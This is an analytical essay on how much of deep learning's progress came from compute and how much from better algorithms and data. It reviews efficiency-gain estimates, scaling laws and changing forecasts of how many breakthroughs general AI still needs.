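Intelligence is probably easier to reproduce if many different designs reach the same results than if just one does. If a share $p$ of the designs researchers might plausibly try will work, they should expect to try about $1/p$ designs before finding one that does. A few years of educated guessing will do if one in five works, but finding a one-in-a-million design would take enormous luck or a deep theory. Many workable designs would also make a stall less likely, because a dead end for one needn't stop the others.

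Image generation fits this pattern fairly well. By 2020, three different kinds of network could produce sharp images, including one that had long lagged behind until researchers simply made it very deep. Then a fourth kind, the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, unexpectedly overtook them all.

The evidence is weaker in language. In 2022 a network without attention matched transformers of similar, fairly modest size. Gwern (2022) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a look back at the original essay, that between attention and much simpler networks "it all washes out at scale", so one might as well use the simplest. According to a later note on the same page, however, the simplest networks are surprisingly competitive in research but "distinctly inferior and not used in practice", though designers do use attention more sparingly than they did.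 Another later note records that mixtures of experts had changed so much by 2025 that they were scarcely recognisable as relatives of the 2021 versions, so work on architecture was evidently still useful.

The simplest designs may have stayed in the laboratory because they work less well at large sizes, or because companies have put so much money and software into transformers that no rival gets a fair test. A fair test would require spending as much on the rival as on a leading model. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. Even if a design could in principle be replaced, using it can save a company a lot of money on compute.

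The larger weakness is that the alternatives aren't independent. They arrange the layers differently but use the same gradient-based training, the same kind of text and the same chips. The success of several architectures is decent evidence that the choice of architecture isn't the main difficulty, but it is hardly any evidence about whether other methods could replace gradient training or text from the internet. If one of those shared ingredients stopped producing gains, all the designs would suffer.

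### The case for many ideas

People who expect that many more ideas are needed can also cite chess. Search plus some clever rules of thumb was enough to beat every human at chess, but the same approach on faster computers wasn't enough for Go, where programs reached the top only when DeepMind added deep learning. Similarly, in image recognition, decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions, get about 45% right on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and no amount of extra effort takes them to the 99% that deep networks reach. On this view, most methods that reach one level of performance can't reach the next, so a method's early success is weak evidence that it will reach the highest level.

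Many methods improve with more computation and then stop being useful, which is a serious objection to a naive reading of *The Bitter Lesson*. A table that stores every text it has seen, and returns whatever most often came next, also predicts better the more it stores. With unlimited text it would be as good as a predictor can be, but nobody thinks this is a route to a machine scientist. A steady trend therefore isn't enough to show that a method needs no further ideas. One also has to explain why this trend, unlike the others, will continue as far as it needs to.

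A second group of objections concerns what neural networks can represent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thought must have a structure like a language, with parts that recombine according to rules, because anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Critics doubted that neural networks would learn such structure. For example, suppose a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones, which all end in 1. It can learn that the last digit is always 1, get every training example right, and fail on every even number. A person would see at once that the rule was to copy the whole number.

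Early language models had failures of this kind. GPT-3 could play a decent game of chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. Patel's Skeptic mentions models that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son. Skeptic also takes low scores on SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs, as a sign that language models can't handle long, connected tasks. GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the bugs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

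Less than two years later, the best score on SWE-bench was about 75% (on a cleaned-up selection of the bugs, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement). By 2026, language models were writing long formal proofs in which a computer could check every symbolic step. Anyone who expected deep learning to stall at symbolic reasoning was wrong. The critics may have been right that the GPT-3 recipe lacked something, but the gap was much smaller than they had feared. The models needed somewhere to keep intermediate results and practice at using them, and they got both by writing out their working and being rewarded for right answers.

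Scale hasn't provided everything its supporters expected either. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest vision models would become resistant to images altered to fool them, without further research on the problem. The prediction was later marked "not yet proven", with a note that researchers had abandoned the line of work. Gwern's guess that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement turned out better.

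### What a few hundred lines leave out

The lines of code that Patel's Believer was talking about would define a model's basic structure, meaning its layers and how they connect. A company also needs code to collect and filter the text, and to split the work between machines. GPT-3's training run would have taken ten years on a computer doing a million billion operations a second, so it had to run on many chips at once, and the chips had to stay in step. Gwern thought OpenAI had stuck with its old design mostly because the software around it already worked.

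Patel's debate contains a rough measure of how much this sort of know-how is worth. In late 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 on standard tests, although by one estimate it had used almost five times the compute. Skeptic took this as a sign that scaling was reaching its limits. Believer thought that Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, hadn't fully caught up with OpenAI's methods. If Believer was right, the difference in methods was worth nearly a factor of five in compute.

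Outsiders can't see most of what went into that difference. A researcher at one of the leading companies told Patel that nothing worth reading gets published any more. A count of breakthroughs based on published papers will therefore be too low, and it's hard to know by how much. The unpublished ideas are probably mostly refinements, since an idea as general as pretraining would be hard to keep secret while thousands of people worked with it, but that is a guess.

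Counting only the ideas that survived also leaves out the effort spent on those that didn't. Rereading papers from the 2010s, Gwern found systems with a dozen components that made a small improvement and then disappeared, and whole subfields that a larger general model had made pointless. Some researchers had the right idea but lacked the compute to make it work. Much of this effort was probably unavoidable, because nobody knew in advance which ideas to keep. Even an idea that can be stated briefly can take decades to find. Patel's Skeptic observes that the transformer came more than twenty years after the LSTM, the 1990s network it displaced.

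However, individual advances have often taken little effort compared with those in other research. Many began as hunches that someone tried before anybody could explain why they worked, and talented newcomers have made useful contributions within months. We would expect this if the field still had many easy discoveries left. The total effort can be large even if each idea takes little, because many people may be searching at once.

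### The shrinking list of missing breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has more than once estimated how many ideas are still missing. In a 2018 interview with Nick Heath of TechRepublic, quoted in Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018), he said that deep learning was "definitely not enough to solve AI" and that it would take "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs". That December he told VentureBeat that a human-level system would probably need several abilities, including concepts, planning, the use of language, symbolic reasoning and transferring knowledge between tasks.

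This list is a good test of Karnofsky's question, because if each intellectual function needed its own algorithm, we would expect nearly every item to require a separate breakthrough. Instead, pretraining on text produced usable language and a fair amount of transfer together, and adding reinforcement learning to the same models produced symbolic reasoning. Long-range planning is further behind. Hassabis never claimed that each ability would need its own breakthrough, so the result counts against the many-algorithms view more than against him.

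Demis Hassabis has since lowered his estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI still needs. The headline of a late-2024 interview, preserved in Lifeboat's *Demis Hassabis, Nobel Prize winner in Chemistry*, gives his estimate as "a handful". In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that AGI would perhaps need "one or two more big breakthroughs", though he allowed that scaling up existing methods might be enough.

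Taken literally, going from six or twelve breakthroughs to one or two means that researchers made between four and eleven of them in just over seven years. It is hard to name that many. The transformer came before the 2018 interview, which leaves pretraining at scale and reinforcement learning of reasoning as the obvious candidates. So either Hassabis counts smaller advances than Karnofsky did, or several of the breakthroughs he expected turned out to be unnecessary. The second explanation is the interesting one, and the fate of his list of abilities gives it some support. (He also runs a company that sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about the later numbers. In 2018 he was running the same laboratory, though, and had similar reasons to be upbeat.)

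His AGI forecast has changed even faster. In January 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, by a demanding definition that includes inventing a theory like general relativity. By October he had told The Wall Street Journal it was two to three years away, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which is a different problem from a shortage of ideas.

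The missing idea that people mention most is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Ordinary networks are bad at this because training on new material overwrites the weights that stored what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis said in January that nobody had solved it, although his company's game-playing programs had done something similar in much narrower settings. Gwern expected in 2022 that large models would simply turn out to be able to do it. According to the later note, research continues to support this, but nobody uses it in practice yet.

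Sutton disagrees with both of them about what the answer will look like. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called language models a dead end. As Patel summarizes his position, no amount of scaling will let them learn on the job; that will take a new architecture, which will make today's methods obsolete. Such an architecture would be a bigger change than anything since 2012, and it might take a long time to find. But even on Sutton's account, only one general method of learning is missing, which would bring the total since 2016 to about four.

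## How much of the advance came from compute and how much from better methods?

A list of breakthroughs gives the transformer one line and a small adjustment to the layers another, even if the first saved a hundred times as much compute. Researchers can weigh ideas against each other, and against money spent on chips, by converting them all into compute. If a new method needs a third of the training compute that an old one needs for the same performance, its efficiency gain is 3. Multiplying a run's training compute $C$ by the efficiency gain $g$ of its methods gives its effective compute:

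$$C_{\text{eff}} = g\times C$$

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient as those of 2014 is therefore equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of training with 2014 methods. Most people call growth in $g$ "algorithmic progress", but it includes better data as well as better algorithms. For that reason, Anson Ho prefers "software progress" in his 2026 Epoch AI essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI*.

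Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so its growth can be divided between the two only on a logarithmic scale, where factors of ten add up. If compute grows 1,000-fold and methods become 10 times as efficient, effective compute grows 10,000-fold. Compute accounts for three of those four factors of ten, or 75%.

### Estimates from past models

One way to estimate $g$ is to compare the compute used by models that reached the same score at different dates. Few models are suitable, and a single unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would give a gain of about 240 million-fold per year.

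Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 language models instead. They started from an ordinary scaling law, in which the error $L$ falls as a model gets more weights $N$ or more training tokens $D$, and let each weight and each token count for more as the years pass:

$$L = E+\frac{A}{\left(N e^{at}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(D e^{bt}\right)^{\beta}}$$

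Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rates $a$ and $b$ measure how fast methods improve. Since training compute is about $6ND$, effective compute grows at the rate $a+b$ even without additional hardware.

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring their error in predicting standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, though later papers usually attach the figure to 2012–2023. Nobody has directly observed a gain that large, and the largest in their data was less than 10,000-fold.

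Training compute grew even faster over the same years, by a factor of about a million by Ho and colleagues' estimate and about ten million by a later one. The 22,000-fold gain from better methods equals 4.3 factors of ten, compared with six or seven for compute. By either estimate, compute accounts for about 60% of the growth in effective compute and better methods for about 40%.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction itself using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Larger models and more data explain about 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and about 93% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the lead authors, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the share from methods had probably shrunk because growth in compute sped up while methods kept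 improving at a steady rate. The split looks more even in image recognition, where Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data.

On these figures alone, intelligence could still require many ideas. A 22,000-fold gain might come from about fourteen separate discoveries that each contributed a doubling, or from one very large discovery and some minor refinements. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it assumes that methods improve smoothly.

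The estimate also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year, which is implausible. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the result. If companies with better methods train on less data, because they can lead the field without more, then the models with the most data tend to have the worst methods. Data then looks less useful than it is, and some of the improvement it produced is counted as progress in methods. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, progress in methods is underestimated. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

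One clue about which case applies is that controlled experiments put the exponent $\beta$ at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in the denominator, so by a rough calculation it could be nine times too high. The 8-month halving time would then become six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and a correction this large is hard to believe, since direct experiments on a single change of architecture have measured gains well above 3. Still, Anson Ho, whose paper the argument challenges, describes it as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

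### Training old and new methods side by side

Whitfill proposes running experiments, so that the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the years that Ho and colleagues had covered. They began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million weights and measured how much compute it then took to reach the same error.

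| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| An optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total into its output) | 1.17 |
| A different timetable for shrinking the steps | under 1.05 |

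Multiplying the gains from individual changes overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the changes at once, the resulting "retro" transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, not the 3.55 times that multiplication predicted. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

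In small-scale experiments, a modern transformer with all the tested changes was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Generous estimates from other papers add a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 76, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by making the models larger. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 20 or 30 million, and fitted a curve to the lowest error each design reached for a given amount of compute:

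$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the unavoidable error. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two curves equal shows that, to match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute that grows as $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the actual runs, the gain was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one.

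The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute. A retro transformer, without the refinements made since 2017, had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those refinements save about the same fraction of compute at any scale.

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected earlier advice on how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. The two approaches perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the second pulls ahead as compute increases, so the mistake mattered little until models became very large.

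Extrapolating both effects to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following sum.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Factors of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes. Mixtures of experts account for most of the factor of 2.6. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

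### What happens to the shares

These figures change the 60–40 split between compute and methods. With a ten-million-fold increase in compute and a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, effective compute grew by 11.3 orders of magnitude. Extra compute supplied 7.0 of these (62%), the two scale-dependent improvements 3.1 (27%), and the scale-independent changes only 0.4 (4%), leaving 0.8 (7%) unexplained. Nearly nine-tenths of the growth therefore came from compute or from methods that need a lot of it to deliver their full benefit. This grouping slightly understates the transformer's benefit at small scale, since it was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models.

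With only 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute, the methods published by 2023 would have been perhaps 20 times as efficient as those of 2012. Better chips gave a larger gain, since Moore's law implies about a 32-fold improvement in a decade.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same comparison for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold given the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, or about half as many doublings, and nearly all of it would have come from the transformer. The dependence on scale may be even stronger, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixtures of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, while two later studies that Forethought cites put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with compute.

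Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on which older method is the baseline. If companies had adopted the transformer and then only trained bigger models, their methods would still have seemed to improve every year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers with mixtures of experts gain about 63% a year relative to the LSTM and nothing relative to a plain transformer. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods therefore probably came from a single discovery that became more useful as companies trained on more chips.

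Two changes account for most of the reconstructed gain, which is good evidence that few ideas were important, at least in pretraining. One of the two corrected a mistake about the ratio of model size to training data. The result is also evidence against the view that compute took the place of ideas. The LSTM would have wasted most of the extra compute, so the single idea of replacing it with the transformer was equivalent to adding a great deal of compute, and the two together were worth much more than either alone.

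### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the headline figures apply to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude that Anson Ho calls heroic. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the curves fixed to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold when they did not.

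The comparison may also be biased against LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers of every size and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better training methods for LSTMs might bring the two slopes closer together.

The shares are more robust than the total. In every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain. Between the earlier version of the paper and the current one, the total fell by about half, from 6,930 to 3,360, while the scale-dependent share only fell from 89% to 88%. The 352 is therefore a rough guess, but the claim that most of the measured gain in pretraining depends on scale is fairly solid.

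A commenter on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, questions how this result fits with the older one. Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from many years, so their fit should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. That's right in principle, but the later models were nearly always bigger, so the fit had trouble separating the effect of size from the effect of date.

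### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data in any of their experiments. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the improvement came from data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. Millidge compares the two models to equally bright children taking an exam, one raised in the jungle and the other drilled for the exam since birth.

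Millidge had little hard evidence and proposed an experiment to get some, which would combine old and new training recipes with old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest from scrapes of the whole web, with a trained filter to pick out the useful pages.

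Better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes gave 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a log scale. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, and multiplying them would give 44-fold. But the newest recipe on the newest data improved on the 2019 recipe and data by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the balance could be different in large ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb nearly everything. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering the text helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think that measuring efficiency understates the value of the work on recipes. Much of that work went into stopping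 large runs from breaking down, and a technique that makes a huge run possible may save no compute in a small one.

The data explanation and the scale explanation mostly concern different measurements, although they seem to be rival accounts of the same 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, which improves little with practice on examination-style questions. Such practice helps much more with answering questions, which is what Patel and Han measured. Most people who talk about AI progress mean how well models answer questions, so data deserves more of the credit for that progress than Gundlach and colleagues' sum suggests.

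If Millidge is right, progress took even fewer ideas than a list of algorithms implies, but some of the cost has shifted to producing training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training examples, each had revenues of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI laboratories that want doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders tried to write down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. On this view, models that need so much prepared material still lack a central part of learning, and covering every human skill this way would be slow and prohibitively expensive. The cost of the material doesn't settle whether models can get beyond what people have written for them.

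### How much is left for other ideas

Byrnes, who describes the post as the work of a non-expert, tries to sort the improvements since 2018 into kinds. By this count, changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the correction to model size, raised efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Better use of particular chips can help a lot, but only up to a limit, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes treats better data as a separate category and doesn't try to express training from human ratings or reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain.

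Nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks seven years later. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that several smaller improvements could explain the fall in cost without any single dramatic idea.

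Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than forty innovations, and that one they left out, a recent optimiser called Muon, gave about a twofold gain by itself. One of the researchers replied that Muon and several others came after 2023, when their study ends. Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after such comments. Even so, a 10-fold gain in about eight years is slow for a field with so many researchers.

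Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be 16,000-fold, and Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and they spend more time waiting for one another, so that useful work drops from 60% of capacity to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. They have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who counts it as better methods and also counts all the new chips as extra compute has counted it twice. (Amodei may have meant only that the rate had recently reached fourfold, as several readers pointed out.)

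### Why some estimates are much higher

Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's performance is falling. For each level of performance on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which weakens confidence in both figures. A critic blamed the high average on two unusually inefficient models. When Scher left them out, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection.

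Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because developers can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Later models may also have trained on more material resembling the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to answering. Scher's figures are therefore good evidence that an ability takes little compute to reproduce soon after it appears, but weak evidence about how much compute it takes to produce the first time.

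Anson Ho's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The main estimates measure rather different things, so they conflict less than they appear to.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
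| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Matching a score already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Anson Ho finds the 10-fold figure puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would make the newer methods nearly a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't differ nearly that much. Better data and scale-dependent gains help explain the gap, but Ho isn't sure they explain all of it. Abilities also kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't explain that, though better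 data might.

The largest gap in this work is reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the early reasoning models' advantage was equivalent to about 10 times more pretraining compute, though it came partly from longer and more expensive answers. Companies publish too little about this stage of training for anyone to work out a trend. Forethought expects the gain to grow with scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes, but found no conclusive evidence of this. The split between compute and methods is therefore best established for the period up to 2023, and much less certain for the techniques behind the 2026 results in mathematics.

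### What compute does to research effort

Compute also affects how hard ideas are to find. An improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may pass over it, while those with more would find it hard to miss. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, rather than the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, and people would notice. If that is typical, large compute budgets partly replace the judgement and patience that finding ideas used to require.

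Byrnes quotes a bolder claim from 2018 by Paul Christiano, a researcher known for early work on training models from human feedback. Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to the state of the art in about three years. That is about 60 person-years, a tiny fraction of the work the field had done. The retro transformer gives the idea some support, since a design from 2017 comes within a factor of 1.33 of a modern one in small models. But that design already includes the transformer, which the students would have to invent.

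A small efficiency gain can still take a lot of work. Large training runs use around 40% of their chips' theoretical capacity, not much more than the 30% that one early project managed on a single chip in 2019. As runs grew to tens of thousands of chips, engineers had to solve new problems with memory and communication just to keep that figure roughly steady. Estimates of effective compute count this work only as more compute, not as better methods.

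## What follows if progress has to be bought with ever more compute?

By most of these estimates, compute and the methods that depend on it account for more than half of deep learning's progress, and companies have had to buy several times more compute every year. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Some conclude that the advance was brute force and so shows little about how hard intelligence is to reproduce. A thief can open a four-digit combination lock by trying all 10,000 settings without learning anything about locks, but at one setting a second, a twelve-digit lock would take over 30,000 years. On this view, AI companies have solved harder problems by spending more on brute force, and progress will stop when the money runs out.

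Others conclude that reproducing intelligence has become mainly a matter of paying for compute. In 2012 nobody could have said how much it would cost to build a machine that could prove new theorems, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. If companies now know what to buy, most of the remaining difficulty lies in getting enough compute, and little of it in finding new ideas. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* comes close to this view, presenting better algorithms and data as important mainly because they let companies use more compute.

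Both readings are consistent with the same facts. Which is closer to the truth depends partly on how steeply compute requirements rise and how long anyone can keep paying for them.

### The price of halving the error

The usual scaling law for a model's error $L$ and training compute $C$ has the same form as the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted:

$$L - E = k\,C^{-b}$$

$E$ is again the unavoidable error, $k$ is a constant, and $b$ sets how fast the reducible part falls. Halving the reducible part takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much compute.

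In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a $b$ of about 0.05. Since 1/0.05 is 20, halving the error means doubling the compute twenty times, or increasing it about a million-fold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.1-fold a year, near the bottom of that range, a million-fold increase takes 9.8 years. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that compute rises a million-fold across OpenAI's chart while the error only falls from 6 to 3.

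The result is very sensitive to $b$, and later fits give higher values.

| Fit | $b$ | Compute needed to halve the error | Time at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole error | 0.050 | 1,050,000-fold | 9.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformer, reducible error | 0.093 | 1,700-fold | 5.3 years |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla law, reducible error | about 0.15 | 90-fold | 3.2 years |

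The 90-fold figure comes from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Much of the gap between the rows comes from $E$. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula sets $E$ to zero, so it treats unavoidable error as error that compute should remove, which makes compute look less effective than it is. Under the Chinchilla law, each halving of the reducible error takes the same multiple of compute, and three halvings take a smaller increase in compute than one halving does under the 2020 formula. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse because the total error falls more and more slowly, but that slowdown occurs because the total can never drop below $E$.

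Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Ord. Combined with growth in compute itself, this means effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, so a million-fold increase takes between five and six years.

### What a small fall in error is worth

Ord argues that extra compute brings poor returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so some improvement was to be expected. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as intractable if the resources it needs grow exponentially, and when they grow as a power of the goal, the power is rarely above 3. Under the 2020 formula, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy (defined as one divided by the error). Ord adds that better methods only lower the constant in front and don't improve the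 scaling.

That last step looks wrong for the transformer, the most important method. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that a halving takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM, but about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. The exact figures may not hold for large models, but a new idea evidently can change how the required compute grows.

There is also a problem with using error to measure what compute buys. The error of a language model is a statistic about how well it predicts tokens, and nobody pays for that directly. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model to connect it to useful work. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the length of task with even odds is

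$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

With a failure rate of 1% per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving the failure rate doubles that length to 138 steps. It also raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%, and a 500-step task from under 1% to 8%. The same improvement can therefore look trivial or dramatic depending on the length of the task.

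The time horizon METR measures has doubled about every six months since 2019, while effective compute, on the estimates Ord cites, grows only about 3.5-fold in six months. If failures per step fell only as fast as the reducible error in the Chinchilla law, each doubling of the horizon would need 90 times the compute. Models have become reliable at long tasks much faster than their skill at predicting text would suggest, probably because of reinforcement learning and writing out intermediate steps. Ord's 70-fold jumps in compute also look better when measured by time horizon, which grew more than fourfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 27-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though methods also improved between models.

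Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. He says the companies were enthusiastic because a big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were worth far more than the cost. But there is a limit to how much more they can spend. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the error halved when compute rose a million-fold, but that after another halving or two "probably it's game over".

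*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query might be worth the money if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The post leaves open whether the world works like that, but mathematics surely does to some extent. A small gain in reliability can be worth a great deal there, because a correct proof settles the question for good and a proof with one fatal gap may be worth little.

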